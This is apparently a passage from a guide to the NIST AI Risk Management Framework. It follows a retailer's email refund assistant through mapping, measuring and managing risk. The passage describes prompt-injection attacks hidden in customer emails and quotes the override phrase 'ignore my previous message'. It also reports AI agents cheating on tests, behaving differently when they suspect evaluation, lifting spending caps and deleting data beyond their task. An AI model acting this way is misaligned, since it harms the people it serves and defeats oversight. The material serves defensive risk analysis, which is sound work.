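The Map function begins with Map 1.1, in which an organisation records what the system is for, who will use it, where it will run, which laws and expectations apply, and what the organisation has assumed. For the retailer, the purpose might be "to decide refund requests of up to $200 that customers send by email". An assistant that starts answering questions about whether a toy is safe for a baby is outside that purpose, and nobody has assessed it for that use.

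Under Map 2.2, the organisation records the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output. The retailer's assistant can read an email that describes a cracked plate, but it can't inspect the plate or tell whether a parcel disappeared after the courier left it at the door. No person checks a refund before the money leaves, and the retailer should record that rather than leave the oversight entry blank.

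Next, Map 4 covers the risks of each component, including software and data from other companies, and the organisation's controls over them. A simple version of this for the retailer lists what goes into the assistant and what the assistant can do.

| Part | Who controls it | Failures to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Input: customers' emails | Anyone who can send an email | Hidden instructions, or an honest complaint that the model misreads |
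| Input: order records | The retailer | A missing delivery record that makes an honest claim look false |
| Input: refund rules in the system prompt | Customer service | A rule that is out of date or that the model does not follow |
| Model weights | The retailer, starting from another company's model | A backdoor, or poor results in some languages |
| Permission: pay refunds of up to $200 | The owner | Payment of a false claim |
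| Permission: reply to customers | The owner | A reply that contains another customer's details |

Only some of these failures need an attacker. The table also shows a problem that the $800 estimate left out. An assistant that can both read orders and send replies might reveal one customer's purchases to another.

Map 1.2 calls for people with different skills and experience to help describe the deployment, and for a record of who took part. What the description covers depends on who writes it. A security engineer will think of hidden instructions, while someone who has answered customers' emails for ten years knows that many customers forget their order number, write in Spanish or dictate messages that their phones transcribe incorrectly. The revision may remove Map 1.2's reference to demographic diversity, but the retailer would still have a practical reason to consult the person who reads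 customers' complaints.

Under Map 5.1, NIST also suggests that an organisation estimate the likelihood and size of each effect from sources such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. These sources are useful for a flaw such as the retailer's prompt injection, which a search of CVE records will not find. The retailer could search the AI Incident Database for failures of other customer-service systems. It could also read a few hundred of its own old emails, from which it would probably learn more about honest customers.

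### The people whom the assistant could harm

The map should cover people who never use the system as well as those who do. For the assistant, the list might include:

- The retailer, which loses money when the assistant pays a false claim.
- Honest customers whose refunds the assistant wrongly refuses, especially those who write in a way that it handles badly.
- Customers whose details the assistant reveals to someone else.
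- Staff who have to deal with angry customers after a decision they did not make.
- Delivery drivers whom the courier company blames when the assistant accepts a false claim that a parcel never arrived.

The drivers are easy to forget because they don't email the assistant and may not know it exists, but a string of false claims could get one of them fired.

Wrongly refused customers could easily be the largest group. Suppose the assistant receives 5,000 honest claims a month, worth $40 each on average, and wrongly refuses 1% of them:

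- Customers wrongly refused = 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 a month
- Money they lose = 50 × $40 = $2,000 a month

If the 1% guess, which has not been tested, is right, these customers would together lose two and a half times as much as the retailer is losing to prompt injection. But the retailer would record the $2,000 as money it had not spent, so a team that watched only the retailer's losses could conclude that the assistant was doing well.

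The $300 tolerance doesn't help here, because it covers only the retailer's own money. The retailer has to go back to Govern and set a second limit, for instance that the assistant may wrongly refuse no more than 1% of honest claims. This limit is harder to justify than the first, because the director may reasonably risk the company's money, but here customers bear the loss and have no say in the limit. Consumer law may also entitle them to refunds, whatever error rate the retailer tolerates. Staff can use the limit to decide when to intervene, but the retailer can't use it to excuse the fifty refusals.

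### How the map decides what testers look for

Under the Measure function, testing starts with the most significant risks the organisation has mapped. If the retailer had mapped only fraud, its testers would send the assistant false claims and hidden instructions. They could then bring the fraud loss below $300 without finding out what had happened to honest customers.

A safeguard against fraud could make things worse for those customers. Suppose the retailer adds a filter that rejects any email containing a phrase like "ignore my previous message", which is common in prompt injection. An honest customer might write, "Please ignore my previous message, the parcel has arrived but the plates are broken." The filter would reject her claim, and a test for fraud would count the rejection as a success. Because the map includes wrongful refusals, the testers know to run honest emails through the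 filter as well.

NIST also expects an organisation to know enough after mapping to make an initial decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The retailer already has its assistant, so under Map 1.4 it should re-examine whether the business case still holds. The retailer might decide that a web form with fixed questions and no language model would handle most refunds just as well.

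No map will include every failure. The retailer's team can list only the harms that it imagines, finds in records or hears about from others. Map 5.2 therefore calls for regular contact with people who know about the system's effects or experience them, and NIST expects organisations to keep mapping as the system and its setting change. For example, if the retailer let the assistant handle exchanges as well as refunds, people might find new ways to cheat or be harmed in new ways.

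### How other organisations use the framework

The US State Department adapted the framework to human rights in its Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. NIST (2025) describes the profile as a practical guide to help governments, companies and civil society design, use and govern AI in a way that respects international human rights.

A profile of this kind can change which harms an organisation identifies under the Map function. A police force that bought a facial recognition system might otherwise record only how often it misidentifies people. If the force also considered human rights, it would have to ask whether people would stay away from a lawful protest because the cameras could identify them correctly. There would be no vulnerability for CVSS to score, since the system would be working as intended.

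But the State Department's profile gives advice for others to apply. It doesn't record how the department managed any of its own AI systems, so it can't show whether the framework prevented harm. OWASP's mapping of AIVSS to the four functions has the same limitation, because it shows only that the functions are a convenient way to organize other people's tools.

Support for the framework is easier to find than evidence that it works. A framework can be very useful for agreeing on vocabulary and still do little to prevent errors such as a false refund. In a 2026 keynote, Schlenoff described NIST's plans for more guidance to help federal agencies use the framework, and quoted IBM's view that the US should use it to bring allies' AI policies closer to its own.

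### Box-ticking

A company could follow much of the framework without making anyone safer. The retailer could publish a policy on "responsible AI", appoint an owner who has no power to switch the assistant off, and copy its description of the deployment from a supplier's brochure. It could leave out inconvenient subcategories, since NIST lets organisations choose which ones to apply. When the fraud estimate came to $800, the director could raise the tolerance from $300 to $1,000 and record that the assistant was within limits.

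Nothing in the framework would stop him. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as voluntary and non-binding. NIST acknowledges that using the framework won't by itself create the right incentives, and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior people. It adds that smaller organisations may face different difficulties from large ones. If a three-person company tried to document all 72 subcategories, it might have little time left to fix problems.

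Making the framework compulsory would not necessarily help. CISA's patching rules are mandatory for federal agencies and have raised the same concern about box-ticking. An agency or company that doesn't want to think about a risk can fill in a mandatory form as thoughtlessly as a voluntary one.

A better protection is to make the entries specific enough to check. If the head of customer service may accept losses of no more than $300 a month, an auditor can compare that figure with the refund records. An entry such as "We manage AI risk responsibly" is too vague to test in this way. Specific entries also leave a record of changes. If a director raises the tolerance to $1,000 after seeing the estimate, both figures remain on file with their dates and a signature, and the increase would be hard to justify if the losses grew.

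This works only if somebody checks the records, and in some industries a supervisor will. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has published a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. It covers a system's purpose, permitted use and level of risk, as well as accountability, outside suppliers, documentation and internal audit. Banks that have carried out Govern and Map properly should already have much of this material. The retailer has no such examiner, so it would depend on its own auditors or perhaps an insurer.

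The AI RMF may also come up in court. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. That is a law firm's prediction about a different NIST document, but lawyers could use the AI RMF in much the same way. However, a map that predicts fifty wrongly refused customers a month could help a plaintiff's lawyer, so a company worried about lawsuits might write a vaguer one.

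There is little evidence on whether the framework reduces harm. In 2023, NIST left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged organisations to check periodically whether it had improved their own risk management. The retailer could do this with little effort by comparing the failures on its map with those that later occur. If 18 of the first 20 serious complaints involve failures that were already on the map, the mapping has at least identified the right problems. If only five do, the team should talk to more customers before writing another policy.

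## Testing and measuring the risk: the Measure function

Most of the retailer's figures so far are guesses. Under the Measure function, an organisation tests its AI system and watches it in use, so that it can replace guesses with evidence. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the function into four categories:

- Measure 1: choose suitable methods and metrics.
- Measure 2: test the system for the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, security and fairness.
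- Measure 3: track risks over time.
- Measure 4: check with users and experts whether the measurements reflect what happens in practice.

Measure 2 has 13 of the Measure function's 22 subcategories. NIST's online Playbook has suggestions for each subcategory. Its chapter on this function, *Measure*, still follows version 1.0 of the framework, and NIST plans to update it after revising the framework.

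| Subcategory | What the organisation does | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records what it will not measure | Count false refunds, wrongful refusals and leaked details |
| Measure 1.3 | Involves people who did not build the system | Borrow a tester from another team |
| Measure 2.3 | Tests in conditions like those of the deployment | Use real refund rules and old emails |
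| Measure 2.4 | Monitors the system in production | Check a sample of refunds every month |
| Measure 2.6 | Checks that the system is safe, stays within the risk tolerance and can fail safely | Switch off the order database and see what the assistant does |
| Measure 2.7 | Evaluates security and resilience | Send emails with hidden instructions |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluates fairness and bias | Compare refusals across languages |
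| Measure 3.2 | Finds ways to track risks that are hard to measure | Give staff a place to report odd decisions |

### Choosing what to count

A good metric for prompt injection is the share of hostile emails that lead to a refund the retailer doesn't owe. The payment log shows whether the assistant paid, so two testers should agree on the result. They would agree less often on whether the assistant "appeared to follow" an instruction. But the payment log doesn't show whether a reply contained another customer's address, so the retailer needs to count leaks separately.

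Testers often use another language model to search the replies for those leaks. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such a model to detect cheating by AI agents. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. If the retailer's checker found four leaks in 1,000 replies but typically missed one leak in five, the best estimate would be five leaks. To learn how many leaks the checker misses, staff would have to read some of the replies themselves.

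A metric can also overstate a model's skill. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from files in the test system. Measure 2.13 covers the metrics themselves, and NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game them.

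### A rate instead of a severity label

Suppose the retailer's testers send 300 emails with hidden instructions to a copy of the assistant, and six produce a false refund. The measured attack success rate is 2%. Another 300 emails might produce three false refunds or ten, so the team also needs to know how far the true rate could be from 2%.

A common way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. If many teams ran the same kind of test and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for low rates. With n attempts, a measured rate of p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

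- Centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)
- Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For six successes in 300 attempts, the centre is 2.6% and the half-width is 1.7%, which gives an interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. With 200 hostile emails a month and $200 per refund, $40,000 is at stake each month:

- Lower estimate = $40,000 × 0.0092 ≈ $370 a month
- Upper estimate = $40,000 × 0.0429 ≈ $1,720 a month

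The range is wide, but all of it is above the $300 a month that the retailer tolerates, so the team has good reason to act without knowing the exact rate. The team could not have made this comparison with a label such as "medium" or "high".

The interval does not account for uncertainty in the guess of 200 hostile emails. If only 100 arrive, the range is about $180 to $860, and the retailer might already be within its tolerance. Searching the mailbox for hidden instructions could improve the estimate with less effort than running more test attacks on the assistant.

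Running ten times as many attempts would make the interval only about a third as wide. With 60 successes in 3,000 attempts, it would be 1.6% to 2.6%, or about $620 to $1,030 a month. Since the first test already shows a loss above the tolerance, the retailer would do better to work on safeguards than to run more attempts.

If the team adds a safeguard, repeats the test and gets no false refunds in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%, because an attack with that rate has a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing 3 by the number of attempts quickly estimates this upper limit. The Wilson interval is a little more cautious and goes up to 1.3%. A rate of 1% would cost $400 a month, so this result would not show that the loss is within the tolerance. To rule out rates above the tolerated 0.75%, the team would need about 400 attempts without a success.

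These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the testers wrote 30 different emails and sent each one ten times, all six successes might come from the same email. They would then have learned that one of the 30 wordings sometimes works. The 95% interval for the share of wordings that sometimes work is 0.6% to 17%, far wider than the interval for 300 independent attempts. The testers should record which wording each attempt used, along with the model version and the system prompt.

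### Tests that resemble the deployment

Results from testing a simplified copy may not apply to the deployed system. If the copy has no access to orders, for example, the assistant may reject a false claim that it would have accepted if it could see a real order. The retailer's testers could use old emails with the customers' details removed, the current refund rules and a payment system that records refunds without sending money. NIST suggests documenting any differences that remain between the test and the deployment.

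Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a similar but much larger simulation, with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Real tasks are useful because they include odd requests and messy files that a test designer might not think of.

Even a realistic test will underestimate a model's failure rate in use if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and extra attempts won't correct the difference. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model often considered that it might be under evaluation. OpenAI also lists this kind of awareness among the limitations of its results.

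AISI's finding doesn't make test results worthless, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving any differently. The concern is greater for tests of whether a model will deliberately break rules than for a test of whether it misreads a Spanish email. But the retailer should avoid obvious clues, such as a customer named "Test User 14", and compare its test results with what happens after launch.

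### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of test emails does not simulate an attacker who rewrites messages that the assistant resists and reuses or shares those that work.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how much results can differ between a commissioned test and a targeted attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's consent. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well this mode resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then developed a targeted attack on the same product that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

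Chance can't plausibly explain this gap. If the firm's 720 attempts were independent, they would rule out success rates above about 0.4% for attacks of that kind. If the ten runs of each scenario count as one attempt, the limit is still about 4%. Rehberger's attack wasn't one of the 72 scenarios, so the firm's result didn't show how often it would work.

His figure is limited too, because it comes from a few attempts with one attack by an expert and doesn't show how often a typical attack would succeed. Heaton's account is a commentary on two separate tests, not a controlled experiment, which would have tested the same attackers with and without the chance to adapt. Still, one attack that works more than half the time is enough to show that 0.00% was not a safe estimate of the risk.

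Public contests bring in many attackers who can adapt. The AI security company Gray Swan (2025) ran one with AISI in spring 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people took part and that every system they attacked failed at least once. Even a low success rate per attempt leaves a system at risk when attackers can make thousands of attempts.

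The results also depend on who attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a contest from November. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the model hardest to break to 11.4% for the easiest. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, so a company that relied on a single tester might wrongly conclude that its assistant was safe.

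The retailer needs both kinds of test. It can repeat the fixed set of 300 emails after each change to see whether the assistant has improved. It can also give a skilled tester two days to attack a copy of the assistant by any means available to a customer, and record how long the first successful attack takes. NIST lists this measure, "time-to-bypass", among its suggested security metrics.

If the tester found a message that worked half the time, and all 200 hostile emails used it, the loss would be $20,000 a month. The range of $370 to $1,720 is valid only while attackers send emails like those in the test set.

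### What published results can add

The retailer can't test every model on the market, so it might use published results to choose which ones to try. Models can differ widely. Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

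Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. A difference of a few points could therefore come from one unusual task. The highest rate, 62.8%, can't, because a model would have to cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach it. The retailer would have good reason to avoid that model for an agent that handles money. But the retailer couldn't use the 0.8% as an estimate of false refunds, since none of the scenarios measures how the model responds to a dishonest customer.

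An average can also hide inconsistency, so one correct decision on each test claim would be weak evidence that the retailer's own assistant is reliable. Testers could send the same claim about a broken plate five times, then reword it, shorten it and add a spelling mistake. If the assistant paid the claim in eight of ten versions, the average would be 80%, but whether a customer was paid would depend on how she phrased her email.

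### Safety and fairness

Under Measure 2.6, a system should be able to fail safely, especially when people use it beyond the limits of its knowledge. The refund assistant is unlikely to injure anyone, but it can still fail badly. If the order database is down, it should pass claims to a person instead of guessing. If a customer asks whether a toy is safe for a baby, it should refer her to staff. The testers can create both situations, and NIST also suggests recreating the conditions of past incidents and near-misses.

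The retailer fine-tuned its model on old customer emails, which may have weakened the original developer's safety training. According to the copy on myctrl.tools, NIST's Generative AI Profile tells organisations to re-evaluate the safety features of a fine-tuned model when its risk exceeds their tolerance. The original developer's test results would not be enough, because they describe the model before fine-tuning.

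To measure wrongful refusals, the testers run 1,000 old claims that staff have confirmed as honest. The assistant refuses ten of them, or 1%, which is the limit the retailer set. The results look much less acceptable when the testers separate them by language.

| Language of the email | Honest claims | Refused | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 850 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
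| Spanish | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 1.8% to 8.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

Customers who write in Spanish are about eight times as likely to lose a refund they are owed. The interval for this group is wide because the test included only 150 of their emails, but the whole interval is above the 1% limit. The retailer has to decide whether that limit applies to each group or only to the average. NIST suggests that an organisation set an acceptable difference between groups and decide in advance how to respond to a larger one.

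Smaller groups are harder to test. If the old emails included 20 from customers who dictate their messages, and the assistant handled all 20 correctly, the true error rate for such customers could still be about 14%. The testers would need to collect more of these emails on purpose. NIST also points out that a system can treat groups similarly and still be inaccessible to some people with disabilities. Comparing error rates would miss a customer who can't use the email form, because her claim would never reach the test set.

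### Measuring after launch

The retailer's tests measure how the assistant behaves on the day of the test. Customers, attackers and the model may change afterwards, so NIST suggests comparing results in production with those from testing. This is difficult for false refunds, because a successful fraud looks like an ordinary payment in the log. Each month, staff could check 200 random refunds against delivery records and the original emails, where an instruction hidden in white text would be easy to find if they looked for it.

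Wrongful refusals leave more evidence if customers can appeal. Suppose staff overturn 25 refusals in a month. The retailer receives about 5,000 honest claims a month, so the 1% rate of wrongful refusals found in testing would mean about 50 a month. The two figures are consistent if half of the affected customers appeal. If staff overturned 60, the assistant would have exceeded its limit even if every wronged customer had appealed. A fall to five would be harder to interpret, because the assistant might have improved or customers might have stopped appealing.

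NIST also suggests comparing an AI system with the people who would otherwise do the work. If the retailer's staff wrongly refused 2% of honest claims before the assistant was introduced, an error rate of 1% would be an improvement. That improvement would not justify ignoring the Spanish-speaking customers, who may have been better off with the staff.

### What the retailer can't measure

Some entries on the retailer's map have no useful test. The model might contain a backdoor that responds only to a certain phrase. The 300 test emails almost certainly don't include it, so even a perfect result wouldn't rule out a backdoor. The team also can't predict how many attackers would use a working message if someone posted it online. When the assistant accepts a false claim about a missing parcel, the retailer may never learn what happened to the delivery driver.

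Under Measure 1.1, the retailer should record these gaps instead of leaving blanks that a reader might take for zeros. NIST suggests justifying each one. For risks that are hard to measure, it also suggests appeals and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find problems). The retailer could ask the courier company to report complaints against drivers. A few reports wouldn't be enough to estimate a rate, but one report that a driver had lost his job over false claims would justify a closer look.

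### Should the framework include a formula?

The retailer had to choose its own metrics, test size and limits. *CORTEX* objects that the AI RMF describes what organisations should do without giving a method for quantifying risk. An organisation that follows the framework may therefore be unable to tell whether a chatbot's false answers are more dangerous than a recommendation system's declining accuracy, or whether retraining has reduced a risk enough. *CORTEX* also argues that auditors struggle to use assessments that don't produce numbers.

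NIST asks for measures of uncertainty, and its Playbook names several standard ones, including confidence intervals. But NIST doesn't say how many attempts are enough, or whether the attackers in a test should be able to adapt. One company could send its assistant 20 old attack emails and report that none succeeded, while another could spend a week on adaptive attacks and report that 5% succeeded. Both could say they had carried out Measure 2.7, and the company with the weaker test would look safer.

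The usual reply is that no single formula would suit every use. *CORTEX* acknowledges that such standards deliberately omit scoring models so that organisations can adapt the standards to their own objectives. The retailer can express fraud in dollars. A hospital would count the dangerous drug combinations its assistant misses, and an employer would compare how its hiring model ranks equally qualified men and women. To put all three on one scale, somebody would have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one missed drug combination. Statistics can't settle that, and a formula would only hide the decision in its weights.

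*CORTEX*'s formula illustrates the danger, since it gives a substantial score even to failures that never happen. The contrast *CORTEX* draws with cybersecurity is also weaker than it seems, because the paper cites CVSS as a tool for quantifying risk, when CVSS measures only severity.

However, NIST could leave the choice of metric open and still expect every published rate to come with the number of attempts and successes, the model version, the uncertainty interval and whether the attackers could adapt. Its profiles could also add minimum tests for particular uses, such as agents that make payments. A shop comparing two refund assistants could then see that one supplier's 0% attack success rate came from 50 fixed emails, while another's 2% came from a week of adaptive attacks. It might sensibly prefer the assistant with the 2% rate.

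## Deciding, treating and monitoring: the Manage function

The retailer estimates that prompt injection costs it between $370 and $1,720 a month, which is more than the $300 it tolerates. Its assistant also wrongly refuses 4% of honest claims written in Spanish, above the limit of 1%. Under the Manage function, the retailer decides how to respond to these results and then checks whether the response worked.

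NIST divides the Manage function into four categories. Manage 1 covers whether to use the system, which risks to treat first, how to treat them and what risk remains. Manage 2 covers keeping the system useful and being able to switch it off. Manage 3 covers other companies' software, models and data. Manage 4 covers monitoring, recovery and telling people about failures.

### Whether to keep the assistant

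NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, warns that AI may not be the right solution for a given task and suggests formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits. Each month, the retailer gains about $2,200 from the assistant after fraud losses, but wrongful refusals cost honest customers about $2,000.

Under Manage 2.1, the retailer also considers alternatives that don't use AI. A web form with fixed questions can't follow hidden instructions, and it would suit the retailer equally well if it saved $2,200 a month. The retailer keeps the assistant for now, provided changes bring it within both limits.

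It then ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available (Manage 1.2). NIST suggests giving priority to physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance and harm to people. The refusals in Spanish therefore come first, because they are four times the limit and may amount to unlawful discrimination. Finding B, the prompt injection, comes second. Finding A, the PyTorch flaw, comes last, although it is the only one of the three with a published score (CVSS 9.3). The ranking shows how much attention each risk deserves, but an engineer may well finish upgrading PyTorch before anyone has agreed what to do about the refusals.

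### Mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept

NIST lists four possible responses to a risk. The retailer could mitigate B by having staff approve large refunds. It could avoid B by taking away the assistant's power to pay refunds, but would then lose much of the $3,000 a month it saves in staff time. It could also accept B, though only the operations director may accept a loss above $300 a month.

The fourth response is to transfer the cost to someone else, and NIST's examples are insurance and warranties. This doesn't suit B, because a policy with a $5,000 excess would pay nothing towards losses of $800 a month. Cover for chatbot errors may also be hard to rely on. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are leaving businesses to pay when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like company policy. Insurance makes more sense for a rare and very large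 loss, such as a $1 million break-in through A. It would not help a customer who gave up after a wrongful refusal.

### A $50 limit

The retailer decides to mitigate B. The assistant may still pay refunds of up to $50, but a person has to approve anything larger. If attackers respond by asking for $50, and 2% of their 200 emails still succeed:

- Expected loss = 200 × 0.02 × $50 = $200 a month
- Loss at the upper end of the measured rate = 200 × 0.0429 × $50 ≈ $430 a month

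The expected loss is within the tolerance, but the upper estimate is not. The loss would exceed $300 if the true success rate were above 3%, and 300 test emails can't rule that out.

The head of customer service, who owns the assistant, could lower the limit to $30. That would cut even the upper estimate to about $260, but more customers would have to wait. She could also order more tests, which might now settle the matter. If 1,200 attempts gave the same 2% rate, the upper estimate would fall just below $300. She chooses the $50 limit and the extra tests. She has the authority to accept an expected loss of $200, but she asks the director to approve a possible loss of $430 until the results arrive.

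The limit creates work for staff and delays for honest customers. If 800 of the 5,000 honest claims each month are for more than $50, and each check takes 90 seconds, staff spend 20 hours a month checking them, which costs $500 at $25 an hour. The limit cuts the expected fraud loss by $600, so the retailer gains only $100, and it would lose money if the true success rate were below about 1.7%. Hundreds of customers also have to wait, perhaps until the next working day, for refunds they used to get in minutes.

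Attackers adapt, which is a better reason for the limit. If they found a message that worked half the time, it would cost $20,000 a month under the old limit and $5,000 under the new one.

Both estimates assume that staff catch every false claim above $50. If attackers kept asking for $200 and staff approved a quarter of the false claims, the loss would be 4 × 0.25 × $200 = $200, the same as before. If staff approved half, it would be $400. A more careful check might take five minutes instead of 90 seconds, which would raise the staff cost to about $1,670 a month.

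The limit also doesn't help customers who are wrongly refused, because nobody reviews refusals. About 30 of the 50 wrongful refusals each month involve emails in Spanish, so the retailer has a Spanish-speaking employee check every refusal of a claim emailed in Spanish. If the assistant also rightly refuses 20 of these claims a month, the employee makes 50 checks, which cost about $100 at five minutes each.

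With both changes, the retailer is still about $2,200 a month ahead. But if staff correct all 30 errors, its customers' losses fall from $2,000 to $800.

### Why the remedy is often a limit on permissions

PyTorch's developers fixed A by changing code. For B, the retailer could fine-tune its model to ignore hidden instructions. If that cut the success rate from 2% to 0.5%, the expected loss would also be $200 with the old limit. However, attackers could keep rewriting their emails until one worked. Rewriting an email can't get a $51 refund past the payment software, because the software checks only the amount, not the email. NIST's suggested controls include business rules of this kind, which restrict what a system may do in certain contexts.

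The rule has to be stored where the model can't change it. A sentence in the system prompt is not enough, because the model may not follow it. A spending cap on a settings page is little better if the agent can edit it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that, in tests by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers, nine out of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.

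Attackers can also stay within a limit by splitting their requests, so someone who wants $200 can send four emails that ask for $50 each. If every attacker did this, the retailer would receive 800 hostile emails and lose 800 × 0.02 × $50 = $800 a month, as much as it lost before. The limit should therefore apply to each customer's monthly total, although a thief could still open several accounts.

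A limit on payments also does not prevent harms that involve no payment, such as the assistant sending one customer another customer's address. To prevent this disclosure, the retailer would need a separate restriction, such as letting the assistant retrieve only the orders of the customer whose claim it is handling.

### One register for both kinds of finding

The retailer's security team already has a list of CVEs to patch. If it kept AI findings in a second list, both lists would require the same staff and money, but no one would compare the risks across them. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends using registers of technology risks as input to a profile of the whole enterprise's risks. NIST takes a similar approach in its draft Cyber AI Profile, which sorts AI security risks under the same outcomes as other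 cybersecurity risks.

In a combined register, A and B have the same fields.

| Field | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32434 | AI-2026-007, a local identifier |
| Flaw | PyTorch can run commands from a doctored weights file | Hidden instructions in an email can cause a false refund |
| System | The assistant's server, PyTorch 2.5.1 | The refund assistant, with its model version and system prompt |
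| Severity score | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) | None published |
| Evidence | Scanner result and CVE record | 6 false refunds from 300 test emails |
| Context | The server loads only the retailer's own weights | Anyone can send an email, and the assistant can pay |
| Estimated loss | $1 million in a break-in, with a low but unmeasured chance | $800 a month before treatment |
| Owner | Head of IT | Head of customer service |
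| Response | Upgrade to version 2.6.0 | Staff approve refunds above $50 |
| Date | Patch deadline: next monthly update | Review in three months |
| Residual risk | None from this flaw after the upgrade | $200 a month, possibly $430 |

The local identifier means nothing outside the company. If a supplier later publishes a CVE for the same flaw, the team should add the CVE identifier to the existing entry. The team has to make sure its software doesn't treat a missing score as 0, or B will drop to the bottom of any list sorted by severity. NIST also suggests recording the date and number of reports, and keeping a separate log of changes to the system and the reasons for them.

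The retailer normally fixes critical flaws within seven days. It lets A wait for the monthly update because an attacker would first need access to the storage that holds the retailer's weights. The retailer records this reason, and a second person checks that it is true. If an engineer wants to try a downloaded model on the same server, the reason no longer holds and the seven-day deadline applies again. After the upgrade, the team repeats its fixed set of test emails, because numerical results can differ slightly between versions of PyTorch and the assistant might behave differently.

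A's entry closes when the scanner finds the new version, but B's stays open because some of the risk remains. NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but $200, 20 wrongly refused customers and a possible backdoor have no common unit, so the retailer lists them separately. Under Manage 1.4, it should document these risks for users and for anyone who acquires the system. If it sold the assistant to another shop, for example, it should tell the buyer about B.

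### Monitoring and the off switch

The retailer had planned to check 200 random refunds a month, which is too few to monitor B. With four false refunds among about 5,000, the sample would contain one roughly every six months. The retailer therefore also uses software to search for hidden text in every email that led to a refund, and staff read the matches. The search will miss instructions in ordinary visible text, so the count is a minimum.

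Under Manage 2.4, somebody must have the means and the authority to switch the system off. NIST's reasons for switching it off include a risk above the tolerance, safeguards that the organisation can't manage, and a coming danger that nobody can fix in time. The retailer sets its threshold at ten confirmed false refunds in a month. If the average is four a month, chance alone would produce ten or more in under 1% of months. An attack that worked half the time would produce more than three a day, so if staff found them promptly, the count would reach ten after about three days, when the retailer would have lost $500.

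At that point, the duty manager cuts off the assistant's access to the payment system, and staff handle refunds by hand. NIST suggests preserving evidence, looking for the root cause and setting conditions for switching a system back on. The retailer should save the original email, the orders the assistant retrieved, the model version and the system prompt, because sending the same email again may not reproduce the failure.

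The OCC's framework for bank examiners covers both "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" controls. A human in the loop approves each action, as with refunds above $50. A human on the loop watches the system and can step in, as with smaller refunds. Watching works only if the damage builds up slowly. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. That is too fast for an off switch to help, so a company has to rely on backups and on not giving the agent permission to delete the database.

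Monitoring also covers what the retailer gets from others (Manage 3). NIST suggests listing pre-trained models in the inventory, checking their performance continually and watching suppliers for warning signs, such as irregular releases or sparse documentation. If the developer of the retailer's original model stopped maintaining it, the retailer might not hear about newly discovered flaws.

Some events should reopen the assessment before the three-month review:

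- **A new model version.** The 2% success rate and the refusal rates describe the old version, so the team has to repeat its tests. It also has to look at A again if the new weights come from outside and PyTorch is still out of date.
- **A new tool.** If the assistant could send replacement goods, a thief could get a $150 coffee machine without asking for a refund, and the $50 limit would not apply.
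- **A higher limit.** At $75, the expected loss from B would already be $300 a month.
- **A reported incident.** This could be at the retailer or at another shop with a similar assistant.

The regular review is still necessary because attackers can find a better message even if the retailer changes nothing. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematics, that supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems.

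### Twenty visa applications

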